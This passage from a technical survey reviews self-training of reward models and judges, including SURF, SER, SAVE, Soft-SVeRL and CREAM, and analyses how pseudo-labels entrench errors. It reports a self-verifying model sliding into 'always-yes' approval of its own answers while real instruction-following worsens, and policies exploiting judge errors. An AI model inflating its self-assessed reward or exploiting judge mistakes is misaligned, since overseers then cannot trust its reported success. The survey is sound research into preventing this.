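Most current methods rely on a confidence filter. Jiang and colleagues examined the images that one such filter rejected halfway through training. They used the hidden labels to find the centre of each class in the network's internal representation, then divided each image's distance to its own class's centre by its distance to the nearest other centre. A ratio of 1 means the image lies on the border between two classes. The ratio averaged 0.57 for accepted images and 1.01 for rejected ones, so the filter was removing the images from which the network could learn where one class ends and another begins.

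Putting the images back with their original pseudo-labels raised the error by 0.2 to 5 points across three methods, with one label per class. Loosening the filter didn't help much either. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 95% to 90%, accuracy on a fixed set of border images barely changed, from 33% to 34%, but the typical probability the network assigned to the correct class fell from about 0.7% to 0.1%, so it was much more confident in its errors. Longer training may explain part of this, since the network with the lower threshold had trained for twice as many iterations by the time of the comparison.

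For a success detector, the border images correspond to near-misses and barely successful attempts, so changing the filter's threshold is no substitute for better labels on those rollouts.

### Letting results correct the labeller

Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, use the true labels to correct the model that produces the pseudo-labels. They train two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels a batch of images, and the student takes one training step on those labels:

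new student = old student − step size × gradient of the loss on the teacher's labels

The new student then classifies a batch of images with true labels. The teacher becomes more likely to give similar labels in future if the student's loss on this batch has fallen, and less likely if it has risen. Training can therefore discourage a wrong pseudo-label even though nobody has labelled that image, provided that learning from it makes the student worse on images with true labels.

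Pham and colleagues first tested this on 2,000 points arranged in two crescents, with only six points labelled. In their typical example, ordinary pseudo-labelling reproduced the errors of a poor initial classifier and misclassified half the points, including some of the labelled ones, while the corrected teacher led the student to separate the crescents. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the method reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for the data-augmentation method also used to train the teacher. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, with 10% of the labels, the method reached 73.9% and the data-augmentation method 68.1%, in single runs. The student also trained on the true labels at the end, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to better pseudo-labels.

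More recent results suggest that this kind of feedback is not enough on its own. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network to correct the rejected pseudo-labels, judging each correction by its effect on the main network after one trial step. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, correcting the pseudo-labels of all rejected images gave 72.0% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% without correction. When a second output also chose which images to reuse, accuracy rose to 77.5%. Each figure comes from one run.

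The trial step has a weakness that matters for judges, because Jiang and colleagues test it on both the true labels and the main network's own confident pseudo-labels, which they treat as reliable. If a policy had learned to produce confident false positives, the test would include them, and a correction that contradicted them could look harmful. Pham and colleagues' teacher gets feedback only from true labels.

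*SemiReward* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2023) retrains the model that checks labels. This model takes an image and a proposed label, and predicts how close the label is to the truth. It first trains on truly labelled images, while a separate network proposes labels that start out random and gradually improve. Later it retrains on a random tenth of a pool that combines the true labels with pseudo-labels it has accepted, treating both as correct. Across image, text and audio tasks, the pseudo-labels it selected were about 2% more accurate than FlexMatch's after the initial training and 3.1% to 3.5% more accurate at the end. Retraining on its own selections therefore did not cancel its advantage, but telling whether retraining helped would require a comparison with a frozen copy.

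### Pretrained models and pooled labels

Many of the earlier methods were designed for networks trained from scratch. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, retested four of them on CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained vision models. They chose hyperparameters without a labelled validation set, which avoids the unrealistic advantage in Arazo and colleagues' experiments. Across 12 settings, fine-tuning the pretrained model on only the few labelled images often matched or beat methods that also used unlabelled images.

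They also tried the simplest form of self-training, in which one adjusted model labels every image and a fresh copy trains on all the labels, unfiltered. Average accuracy rose by about a point in two of four combinations of model and adjustment method, and fell by one and three points in the other two. When the labels came from several models with different pretraining and adjustment methods, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points over true labels alone in all four combinations. Models with different backgrounds make different mistakes, so a vote among them removes some errors that one model would pass on to its copy, but not the errors they share.

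Wen and colleagues' early help may prevent some mistakes from taking hold, but a model that starts well can still get worse by training on its own labels. Zhang and colleagues took DINOv2 models already trained on the true labels and continued training them with SoftMatch, which gives less weight to uncertain pseudo-labels. Accuracy fell on all three datasets they tried, for example from 68.4% to 63.5% on photographs of textures.

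### A fixed pool and a moving one

In most of these experiments, the model trains repeatedly on the same images. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) comes closer to a judge's situation by adding new images each round. The original source labels some of them, the latest model labels the rest, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Wrong labels stay in the dataset permanently, whereas Arazo and colleagues replaced their pseudo-labels after every epoch.

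Taori and Hashimoto track how far a model's predictions exaggerate a pattern in the original data, such as the share of dogs. Suppose that each round adds m true labels and k model labels, and that training exaggerates the pattern in its data by at most δ. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total exaggeration never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ

That is 2δ if half the new labels are true and 5δ if a fifth are. In a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the images were dogs, the predicted share of dogs rose over 90 rounds by 0.3 points when half the new labels were true and by 0.8 points when a fifth were. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.

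The result was worse on imSitu, a dataset of images of people doing everyday activities. About 70% of the labels in the selected activities were female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate had risen to 95% when half the new labels were true and 97% when a fifth were. With δ at about 20 points, even the tighter bound on the rate is 110%, which is too high to rule out any outcome.

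New images arrived in every round, but always from the same source. Taori and Hashimoto assume that a tagging model's predictions don't affect which photographs people take. In work on models that keep adapting after deployment, the images change over time. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes how small biases can concentrate pseudo-labels on fewer classes even when the incoming images are roughly balanced. This collapse isn't inevitable. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no lasting decline for three methods over 256 batches of CIFAR-10 images with changing kinds of corruption. The model's labels don't determine which images come next in either case.

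Like an image classifier, a judge retrained on a stored collection of rollouts could overfit to wrong pseudo-labels. But while a policy is learning, its rollouts depend on the labels, so the near-misses that a judge accepts can become more common, as in the earlier worked example. By contrast, cats that an image classifier mistakes for dogs remain the same share of the pool.

This affects how well the remedies transfer to reward models and success detectors. A minimum number of true labels in each batch should still stop pseudo-labels from dominating the loss. But Arazo and colleagues' 500 labels described the same pool of images throughout training, while a judge's old labels may describe failures that the policy no longer produces. Some of the true labels would therefore have to come from recent rollouts. The term that keeps classes balanced is harder to adapt because it requires the correct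 share of each class in advance. For a success detector, that share is the policy's true success rate, which training is meant to change. A fixed value would push an accurate judge to reject real successes as the policy improved, and a value estimated from the judge's own verdicts would include the judge's errors.

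## Reward-model experiments with most human labels withheld

To test how well a reward model can learn from its own labels, researchers take a task with plenty of human preference labels, hide most of them and have the reward model supply the missing ones. They compare the result with a reward model trained only on the few visible labels, and with one trained on many more. In simulated control, the agent generates the unlabelled data, so its policy can influence what the reward model learns from. In the language studies, the answers stay fixed, as the photographs do in the image experiments.

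### Pseudo-labels from the agent's own buffer

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that learn to walk or handle objects. The agent stores its experience in a buffer, and a teacher compares pairs of segments, each 50 to 60 steps long. The teacher is a program that reads the simulator's true reward, so its answers are outside labels and are never wrong. The reward model scores each step between −1 and 1 and totals the scores for each segment. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the two totals into a probability that the teacher prefers one segment to the other.

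The system also draws other pairs from the buffer at random. The reward model gives each of these a hard pseudo-label in favour of the segment it rates higher. A confidence filter drops the pair unless the model's probability for that label exceeds a threshold, which is 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task. Training minimises

loss = error on the teacher's labels + λ × error on the pseudo-labels that pass

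with λ = 1. Each batch contains four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, because many of them will fail the filter.

A small difference in reward at each step is enough to meet a 99% threshold. The two totals must differ by 4.6, which over 60 steps is an average of only 0.08 per step. A reward model that slightly overrated a hovering gripper at every step could therefore label the whole segment with near certainty.

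The second technique, temporal cropping, creates more training examples. The program cuts both segments of a pair from 60 steps to the same random length between 45 and 55, starting at a random point in each, and keeps the original label. This assumes that someone who prefers one segment to another would still prefer it if both were slightly shorter or shifted in time.

Park and colleagues added pseudo-labels and cropping to PEBBLE, an existing method that learns a reward model while the policy trains. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, the combined method matched an agent trained directly on the true reward using 400 queries to the teacher. PEBBLE alone did far worse with 400 queries and needed 2,500 to do comparably well. On a walking task, the techniques helped with 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, most of all with 50 and 100. Each technique improved PEBBLE on its own, and using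 both worked best. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled one also made them slightly worse, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to the unlabelled data.

In these experiments the policy produces the data, the judge labels much of it, and the policy learns from the retrained judge, yet performance improves. One reason may be that the teacher keeps supplying labels from outside this loop. In the window task, the teacher answers ten queries every 5,000 steps, so 400 queries last for 200,000 steps. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) built on the same method and updated the reward model only while queries remained, so the judge was never retrained on pseudo-labels without new answers from the teacher.

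Park and colleagues train three copies of the reward model and ask the teacher about the pairs on which the copies disagree most. If all three confidently make the same mistake about a pair, however, the teacher is unlikely to see it, and the wrong pseudo-label easily passes the filter. Asking about the highest-scoring images, as Singh and colleagues do, would be more likely to catch the mistake. The high success rate in the window task suggests that no such mistake did lasting harm, but it doesn't show how many pseudo-labels were wrong during training.

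### The similarity trap

Kang and colleagues question the assumption that similar segments deserve similar labels. In their example, people prefer a car that drives straight to one that weaves but avoids pedestrians. But people prefer the weaving car to a third car that drives just like the first, except that it fails to avoid a pedestrian at one step.

The reversal can be large. In an invented example, a step of straight driving is worth 1 point, a step of weaving 0.6, and hitting someone −100. Over 50 steps, the straight driver scores 50, the weaving driver 30, and the straight driver with one collision −51. The two straight drives are identical for 49 steps, but one scores higher than the weaving drive and the other scores lower. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap.

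The trap causes trouble for consistency training, in which a model must give the same label to an input and a slightly altered copy, as Wei and colleagues' theorem requires. If the alteration reverses a preference, the copy gets the wrong label. Comparing the two straight drives directly can also fail, because a half-trained reward model may not detect the collision. It then labels the pair 50–50, and its successor learns from that label to ignore the one step that matters.

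Kang and colleagues combined PEBBLE with plain pseudo-labelling and with three kinds of consistency training, which multiplied each state by a random number between 0.995 and 1.005. On two locomotion tasks, with 100 and 1,000 queries, consistency training did as well as plain pseudo-labelling or better. On two manipulation tasks, with 400 and 2,000 queries, consistency training did poorly. They attribute this to the precision needed to handle objects, which means small differences more often decide between success and failure.

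That is plausible, but the evidence is a set of learning curves averaged over three runs. The alterations were also tiny. If the same factor multiplies every coordinate, a 2 cm gap between gripper and handle changes by at most a tenth of a millimetre, which would rarely reverse a preference. A more direct test would be to count how often the altered pairs should have had the opposite label.

Their remedy, peer regularization, subtracts a second loss, which compares the model's prediction for one pair with the label of an unrelated pair:

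loss = error against the pair's own label − error against another pair's label

Both terms push in proportion to the gap between label and prediction, but the subtracted one uses the average label in place of the pair's own, so the prediction cancels:

push = (label − prediction) − (average label − prediction) = label − average label

Suppose the average label is 0.5 and the reward model gives a pair a soft pseudo-label of 0.7. Ordinary training would hold the prediction at 0.7, but with peer regularization the upward push on the prediction stays at 0.2 even when the prediction is 0.9 or 0.99. Kang and colleagues cite a theorem that similarly implies that, at the optimum, the model gives one of the two segments zero probability of being preferred.

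Peer regularization counteracts the 50–50 labels that the similarity trap produces, but it also reinforces mistakes. If a pair's pseudo-label is above 0.5 but its correct label is 0, peer regularization still drives the prediction towards 1. The method therefore depends on most pseudo-labels starting on the right side of 0.5.

Peer regularization matched or exceeded the performance of PEBBLE and SURF on four manipulation tasks. It reduced performance on locomotion tasks, which Kang and colleagues attribute to reduced exploration. They also report that the method performed better than the alternatives when the teacher made mistakes. They tested this on a walking task, so the result is hard to reconcile with the drop in locomotion performance.

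### Filtering by disagreement

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a second condition to the confidence filter: agreement among three reward models, which are trained on 100 labelled pairs. While the policy learns, it generates new rollouts in a simulator learned from stored data. A pair of these rollouts passes the filter if the three models' average confidence is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the standard deviation of their probabilities is below 0.05 or 0.08.

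On three tasks with a simulated hand, 85.4% of pseudo-labels were correct without a filter. The confidence condition alone raised this to 86.0%, the disagreement condition alone lowered it to 85.1%, and the two together raised it to 87.4%. About one in eight of the labels that passed both conditions was still wrong. The three models learned from the same 100 labels, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

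Even so, on two locomotion datasets, the reward model trained without the filter predicted true rewards less accurately than one trained on the 100 labels alone, and its scores collapsed into a narrow range.

How much pseudo-labels improved the policy depended on the algorithm that trained it. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, one algorithm averaged 59.4 on locomotion with 100 labels, 64.4 with pseudo-labels added and 64.5 with 2,000 labels. Another improved from 65.2 to only 66.4 with pseudo-labels, but reached 77.9 with 2,000 labels. Almost all of that 11.5-point gap came from two datasets with a large amount of expert behaviour. Liu and colleagues attribute it to a lack of coverage, because the stored behaviour was too narrow and so were the pairs generated from it. They also warn that a stricter filter improves the labels but narrows the data further.

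### Self-Evolved Reward Learning

Huang and colleagues, whose convergence theorem assumes reliable confident labels, also tested their method on language models. They call it Self-Evolved Reward Learning, or SER. Each question in the training data comes with two answers. A reward model first trains on 15% of the labelled pairs, then scores both answers to each remaining question on a scale from 0 to 1. Two filters decide what it trains on next:

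1. The first keeps a pair if one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
2. If too few pairs qualify (the example given is 600), the second filter keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3.
3. If that doesn't produce enough pairs either, training stops.

The pairs that pass join those from earlier loops, and the reward model retrains on all of them. An early mistake can therefore stay in the training set.

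Huang and colleagues tried three threshold settings and chose the loosest, 0.55 and 0.45, because it gave the most consistent improvement. Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that their loosest threshold did worst. The second filter is for harder comparisons, in which both answers are good or both are bad. It can accept a pair scored 0.95 and 0.60, which the first filter rejects. But it is stricter about the gap between the scores, requiring 0.3 where the first can accept barely more than 0.1.

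Most of the improvement came in the first loop, which added 4.54 percentage points on average. The second loop reused the first filter and helped least, even reducing accuracy for Llama 2 13B trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that more easy examples add little once the model can already tell good answers from bad. In the third loop they switched to the second filter, and accuracy rose again.

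The table shows averages over three language models, on test pairs with known preferences.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | After SER | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful dialogue) | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summarize | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| StackOverflow | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average gain was 7.88 points, and the final accuracy was about 0.3 points below that of training on all the labels. In five of the twelve, SER did better than training on all the labels. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so in that dataset SER replaces another model's labels rather than human ones. On StackOverflow, training on the first 15% of the labels already achieved most of the available accuracy, which left little for pseudo-labels to add.

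Self-training still benefited from more human labels. With Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, SER reached 68.56% using 15% of the human labels and 71.83% using 60%, while training on all the labels without self-training reached 70.45%. When GPT-4o supplied the initial 15%, SER reached 67.64%. Self-training with 60% of the labels may have beaten the full set because the filter removed pairs on which people's choices were close to arbitrary, but Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

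### Averages that rise while a category falls

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler procedure. The reward model predicts which of two answers is better, and the prediction becomes a hard pseudo-label if the model is at least 80% confident. Each round starts with the true labels and adds a fresh set of pseudo-labels, so old mistakes don't stay in the data. But the model carries over between rounds and can repeat them.

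Gemma 2B started with a quarter of the labels in a collection of about 700,000 pairs, and Llama 3 8B started with a sixteenth. A third model, PairRM, was already a trained reward model and received no further labels. RewardBench tests models on four categories of answer pairs, and random guessing would score 50%. Llama's average accuracy on it rose from 68.8% to 84.2% over three rounds, compared with 86.2% when trained on all the labels. Accuracy changed less uniformly across the categories for the other two models.

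| Accuracy | Gemma: average | Gemma: Reasoning | Gemma: Chat Hard | PairRM: average | PairRM: Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.3% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 53.3% |
| After training on some labels | 52.4% | 51.6% | 36.0% | – | – |
| Round 1 | 55.3% | 41.4% | 37.1% | 68.7% | 43.2% |
| Round 2 | 62.2% | 68.1% | 37.1% | 69.0% | 38.4% |
| Round 3 | 62.5% | 66.3% | 35.7% | 70.1% | 43.0% |
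| All labels | 65.8% | 68.8% | 37.5% | – | – |

Pseudo-labels didn't cause Gemma's poor result on Chat Hard, although it looks like an entrenched error. Accuracy dropped during the initial training on true labels, and the model trained on all the true labels did about as badly. He et al. point out that Chat favours long answers and Chat Hard favours short ones, so a small model that learns to do well on one may do worse on the other. Labels from an outside source protect against the judge's mistakes, but the model can still learn any bias those labels contain.

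Gemma's Reasoning score fell by ten points in the first round but rose by nearly 27 in the second without any new outside labels, so a drop isn't always permanent.

PairRM gives more reason to suspect confirmation bias. It trained only on its own pseudo-labels, and over three rounds its accuracy on Chat Hard fell from above chance to below it while its average rose by 12 points. Most of that rise came from the Safety category, where accuracy went from 39.8% to 88.9%. No version of PairRM was trained on true labels for the same pairs, so the choice of pairs, rather than wrong pseudo-labels, could have caused the fall in Chat Hard.

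*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels in training. Its reward model writes a critique and then chooses between two answers, eight times for each pair. With Qwen3-8B, training on the majority verdict raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 71.7%, but accuracy on one of them fell from 78.8% to 74.2%. Training on human labels gave an average of 72.5%.

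Their own method reached 73.5%. It rewards critiques that resemble one another, and it combines the current vote with a memory of earlier labels:

pseudo-label = sign(current vote + average of earlier pseudo-labels)

Both terms run from −1 to +1. The memory keeps one unusual vote from changing a label, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. If the original model wrongly labels a pair +1, the memory starts at +1. Even if all eight critiques then favour the other answer, the sum is zero and the pair only drops out of that round. Reversing the label takes another strong vote in a later round, and training lasts only four epochs. Under this rule, the influence of noisy early labels diminishes only if the model's later votes strongly favour the other answer, although Liang and colleagues say that it diminishes as rounds accumulate.

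Other methods try to limit early errors. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) prioritizes the true labels early in training, while the scores of good and bad answers still overlap, so that the model is less likely to reinforce wrong pseudo-labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that labels a new batch of pairs in each round, filters out unreliable labels and adds the rest to its existing data. A mistake that gets past the filter would remain in the data.

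### What an accuracy score hides

On HH-RLHF, SER raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 56.9% to 68.56%, a net gain of about 117 correct judgments per 1,000 pairs. The model could have corrected 117 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 250 and made 133 new ones. Either way, it still misjudges about 314 pairs per 1,000, and accuracy doesn't distinguish mistakes made with 51% confidence from those made with 99%. Accuracy was also measured on different pairs from the ones the model pseudo-labeled, so it doesn't show how the model treats its own wrong pseudo-labels.

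In the experiments by He and colleagues, Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy more closely after three rounds, especially for its most confident verdicts. This is evidence that Gemma did not become more overconfident overall. But calibration is also an average, so the remaining mistakes could still all involve one type of answer, such as long ones.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure how scores compare between questions. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give an example with two questions. The good and bad answers score 101 and 100 on the first question, and 1 and 0 on the second. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but it scores the bad answer to the first question far above the good answer to the second. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% if every good answer is compared with every bad one.

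The loss used in retraining depends only on the gap between a pair's two scores, but SER's first filter applies fixed thresholds to each answer's score. A pair scored 0.60 and 0.40 passes, while one scored 0.80 and 0.60 doesn't, even though the gap is 0.20 in both. Which pairs enter the next training set therefore depends partly on the absolute level of the scores, which the loss doesn't determine. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by pushing the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. They also recalibrate the scores using only true labels and restart the reward model from random weights in each round. Restarting prevents old errors from carrying over through the old weights, though they can still carry over through the new pseudo-labels.

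SER withheld the human labels for 85% of its training pairs from the reward model, and these labels would allow a much more direct test. Comparing them with the pseudo-labels after each loop would show how many first-loop mistakes remained in the third loop and whether the model had become more confident in them. It could also help explain the weak second loop, since ordinary overfitting and growing confidence in wrong labels can both reduce test accuracy.

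### A policy outside the loop

Huang et al. used SER's finished reward model to train policies with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared them with policies trained with the full-label reward model on a set of test conversations. The SER policy based on Llama 3 8B won 96 comparisons, lost 114 and tied 110, and the one based on Mistral 7B won 61, lost 45 and tied 214. He et al. also tested their judge by training a policy, but they used the existing answer pairs, which the judge had relabelled. The policy scored 2.29 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 1.76 when the judge had trained only on the initial labels.

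Both results suggest that a self-trained judge can be useful for one round of policy training. In neither study did the trained policy write new answers for the judge to label. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger policy could write better answers and so improve the judge further, but they didn't run the experiment because of the computing it would require.

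## Language-model judges updated on the current policy's answers

Two studies from May 2026 ran the full loop. In one, a reward model became slightly more accurate. In the other, a model that verified its own answers became much worse at following instructions.

### SAVE: grading answers against a predicted average

Wang and colleagues, who cited drift and labelling costs as reasons to retrain, call their method SAVE. It starts with a 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data. They add a second output, the value anchor, which predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Before the loop begins, they train the anchor on the scores of 16 answers per prompt and keep the rest of the reward model frozen. Each of the 320 training steps then goes as follows.

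1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system subtracts the anchor from each score: a = R(answer) − V(prompt).
3. A confidence filter drops answers that score too close to the anchor.
4. Answers above the anchor count as good and answers below it as bad. The system skips any prompt that doesn't have both.
5. The reward model trains to score the good answers above the anchor and the bad ones below it. The anchor then moves towards the average score of the group.
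6. The updated reward model scores and filters the same answers again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

The filter keeps an answer if σ(|a|) ≥ μ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At first μ is 0.75, so a score has to be at least 1.1 points from the anchor. By the middle of training μ has fallen to 0.5. Since σ(0) is also 0.5, every answer passes the filter from then on, however ambiguous it is.

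The loop uses no outside labels. If the reward model scores a false answer above the anchor, the next update treats that answer as good. When it is the only answer in its group treated as good, its loss is −log σ(a), the usual loss for a hard pseudo-label, which pushes the score up however high it already is.

The loss works differently when a group contains several good answers. With n of them, it is

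loss = −(1/n) Σ log [exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(V) + Σ exp(Rⱼ))]

where both sums run over the good answers. An answer's score rises if its fraction in the square brackets is below 1/n, and falls if the fraction is above 1/n. In an example from the paper, the policy has to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. It answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are both correct. They score 7.469 and 7.719, and the anchor is 5.375. If these were the only good answers, their fractions would be 42% and 53%, so the lower score would rise and the higher one would fall. SAVE therefore has a partial brake on growing confidence: an answer that scores far above the other good answers moves back towards them, although it still counts as good.

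### The lemma behind SAVE

Wang and colleagues argue that a learning policy supplies useful training data because it seeks out answers that the reward model misjudges. To formalise this, they split each score into the true reward and an error, ε. Let g be the direction in which the policy normally updates, towards higher scores minus the penalty for drift. Their lemma concerns the quantity

M = reward model's loss on its own labels − β × drift

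and it states that a small step along g increases M under three conditions:

1. The step increases the average of ε² over the policy's answers.
2. The reward model's loss rises by at least c times as much as that average, for some c above zero.
3. The increase in β × drift is smaller than c times the increase in the average.

The second condition implies that the loss rises by at least c times the increase in squared error, and the third implies that the drift term subtracts less than that.

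The first condition describes overoptimisation and is plausible. The second is doubtful in the cases that matter most for confirmation bias, because the loss compares the scores with labels derived from those same scores. If a group has one good answer, scored 1.1 points above the anchor, that answer adds 0.29 to the loss. If the reward model overrates the answer and scores it 4 points above the anchor, it adds only 0.02, so the loss falls as the error grows.

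Even when all three conditions hold, the lemma implies only that the policy finds answers on which the reward model's self-labelled loss is high. Whether reducing that loss also reduces ε depends on whether the labels are right.

### What SAVE gained

The main test uses six reward-model benchmarks, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the loop | 76.0% |
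| Further training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |
| SAVE without the gradually loosening filter | 76.6% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| Highest and lowest answers paired | 76.1% |
| Group mean in place of the learned anchor | 68.6% |

Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group gained almost nothing. For the two film answers, this method would train the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. Since both answers are correct, the model could do so only by learning some irrelevant difference in wording.

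Using the group mean instead of the learned anchor was far worse, even though the anchor learns to predict that mean. One likely reason is that, unless all the scores are equal, some answers always score above the group's mean and others below it, so even sixteen correct answers would be split into good and bad ones. A learned anchor can lie below all sixteen scores, in which case SAVE skips the prompt.

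Freezing the policy reduced the average by 0.8 points, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their lemma. This is weak evidence, because about two thirds of the difference comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. The average was also 76.5% when the policy kept learning but used GSPO, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

With a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B, SAVE reached 76.7%. Scores improved on five benchmarks, but accuracy on PPE Preference, which consists of people's choices between chatbot answers, fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on PPE Preference rose slightly, to 68.6%.

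Policies trained with the retrained reward model also did better when GPT-4.1-mini compared their answers with those of a stronger model. Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate was 51.7% when it trained against the original reward model and 53.3% when it trained alongside SAVE. A new policy trained against the finished reward model did best, at 54.2%.

### One model that answers and verifies

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used a single model, Command R7B, both to write answers and to judge them. Another model first turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contains exactly three bullet points. Command R7B then writes several answers and checks each one against every item on the list. An answer's reward depends on the share of items Command R7B approves.

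Dash and colleagues measured the results on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. Without safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves almost every item, whether or not the answer satisfies it. Once every answer gets the same reward, the policy also has nothing to learn from.

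They give two causes. The first is that the model probably has the same blind spots when it verifies as when it writes, so its wrong labels fall on the kinds of answer it tends to produce. The second is the shared weights. The quantity that training tries to increase is

expected reward = Σ (probability of answer × verdict on answer)

With a separate verifier, the policy can increase this only by changing how often it gives each answer, but a shared model can also increase it by giving the same answers more favourable verdicts. Standard policy-gradient methods treat the verdicts as fixed numbers when calculating an update, so they don't directly train the model to give more favourable ones. But the update still changes the weights that produce the next verdicts, and the reward doesn't penalise a drift towards "yes".

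An experiment by Dash and colleagues helps separate the two causes. They used a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier, which starts with the same blind spots but can't become more permissive. The policy scored 73.89% at the start and 73.83% after 200 steps. The fixed verifier's wrong labels seem to have prevented improvement without causing a collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the run that collapsed lasted twice as long.

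Better verifiers that were kept fixed worked well despite making many mistakes. On the initial policy's answers, GPT-OSS-20B approved 87% of the checklist items that were satisfied and 28% of those that weren't. The difference between these rates, which Rad and colleagues call J, is 0.59, well above zero, where learning changes direction. The policy reached 82.41% after 200 steps and 84.20% after 500 with this verifier, and 84.00% and 85.00% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. With a program that checked the requirements exactly, it reached 88.92% after 500 steps.

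Using the same model as policy and judge is not always harmful. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had a model write feedback on its own maths solutions and then revise them, but an answer key determined the reward. The model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. Wrongly approving a solution could waste a chance to revise it, but couldn't earn the model any reward.

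Their main method also retrains a verifier on the current policy's attempts. A copy of the verifier is given the reference solution and criticises the attempt, and the verifier learns to produce the same criticism without the reference. Unlike SAVE, this method takes its labels from outside the loop. Before this training, the verifier's scores rose as the policy revised its solutions, while accuracy stagnated. Afterwards, when the verifier accepted the same share of solutions, the accepted ones were correct about three to five times as often.

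### Repairing the shared model

Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared model by combining true labels, a penalty and self-labelled examples. The score started at 73.89%, and the table shows the results after 100 steps.

| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Gold labels and a strong penalty, three votes per item | 74.77% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Confident self-labelled items added | 76.27% |
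| Eight votes per item instead of three | 77.02% |

Gold labels are known verdicts, supplied from outside the model, on a fixed set of answers and checklist items that the model uses to practise verification. The penalty lowers the verifier's rate of "yes" on items that received at least one "yes" vote in an answer that failed overall. Reducing the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 helped, probably because a strong penalty also suppresses correct approvals. However, the verifier's own votes decide which answers failed, so the penalty misses any answer that the verifier wrongly approves on every item. If the verifier approved everything, only the gold labels would still counteract the collapse.

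The self-labelled items come from the current policy's answers. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and a negative one if at most 37.5% are. A positive label therefore requires three of three votes or six of eight. As with majority votes, extra votes reduce random variation but let through more of the verifier's consistent mistakes. If the verifier wrongly approves an item 90% of the time and its votes are independent, the item becomes a positive example with probability 73% under three votes and 96% under eight. The improvement from 76.27% to 77.02% suggests that reducing noise helped more than this effect hurt, at least over 100 steps.

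All four runs used gold labels, so none of them tests whether self-labelled items would help without an outside source of correction. They were also much shorter than the run that collapsed, and a score of 77% after 100 steps doesn't show that the model would remain stable for 400.

The difference in training length also makes it hard to compare the repaired model with separate verifiers, which were larger models and took the policy to 84% or 85% after 500 steps. The shared model's lower score could be due to shorter training, a weaker verifier or the shared weights.

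### Self-rewarding language models

In Soft-SVeRL, the model's verdicts act as rewards within each training run. An older approach, the self-rewarding language model, works in rounds. The model writes several answers to each prompt, ranks them itself, and trains to prefer the best answer to the worst. The improved model writes and ranks the answers for the next round.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied this with models of about 7 billion parameters. Models of that size are unreliable when asked to grade answers in words, so they used a score based on probabilities:

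score = log(current probability of answer) − log(original probability of answer)

An answer ranks highly if training has already made it more common. Preference training then widens the gap on this measure between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers. If a wrong answer ranks first, the next update tends to increase its lead. The convergence theorem shows that the loss never rises when the model alternates between choosing the labels that fit it best and training on them. This would be true even if every label were wrong, so the theorem doesn't rule out reinforcing wrong answers.

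They tested the models on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions. Llama 3 averaged 80.24% before the first round of self-rewarding.

| Average accuracy after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

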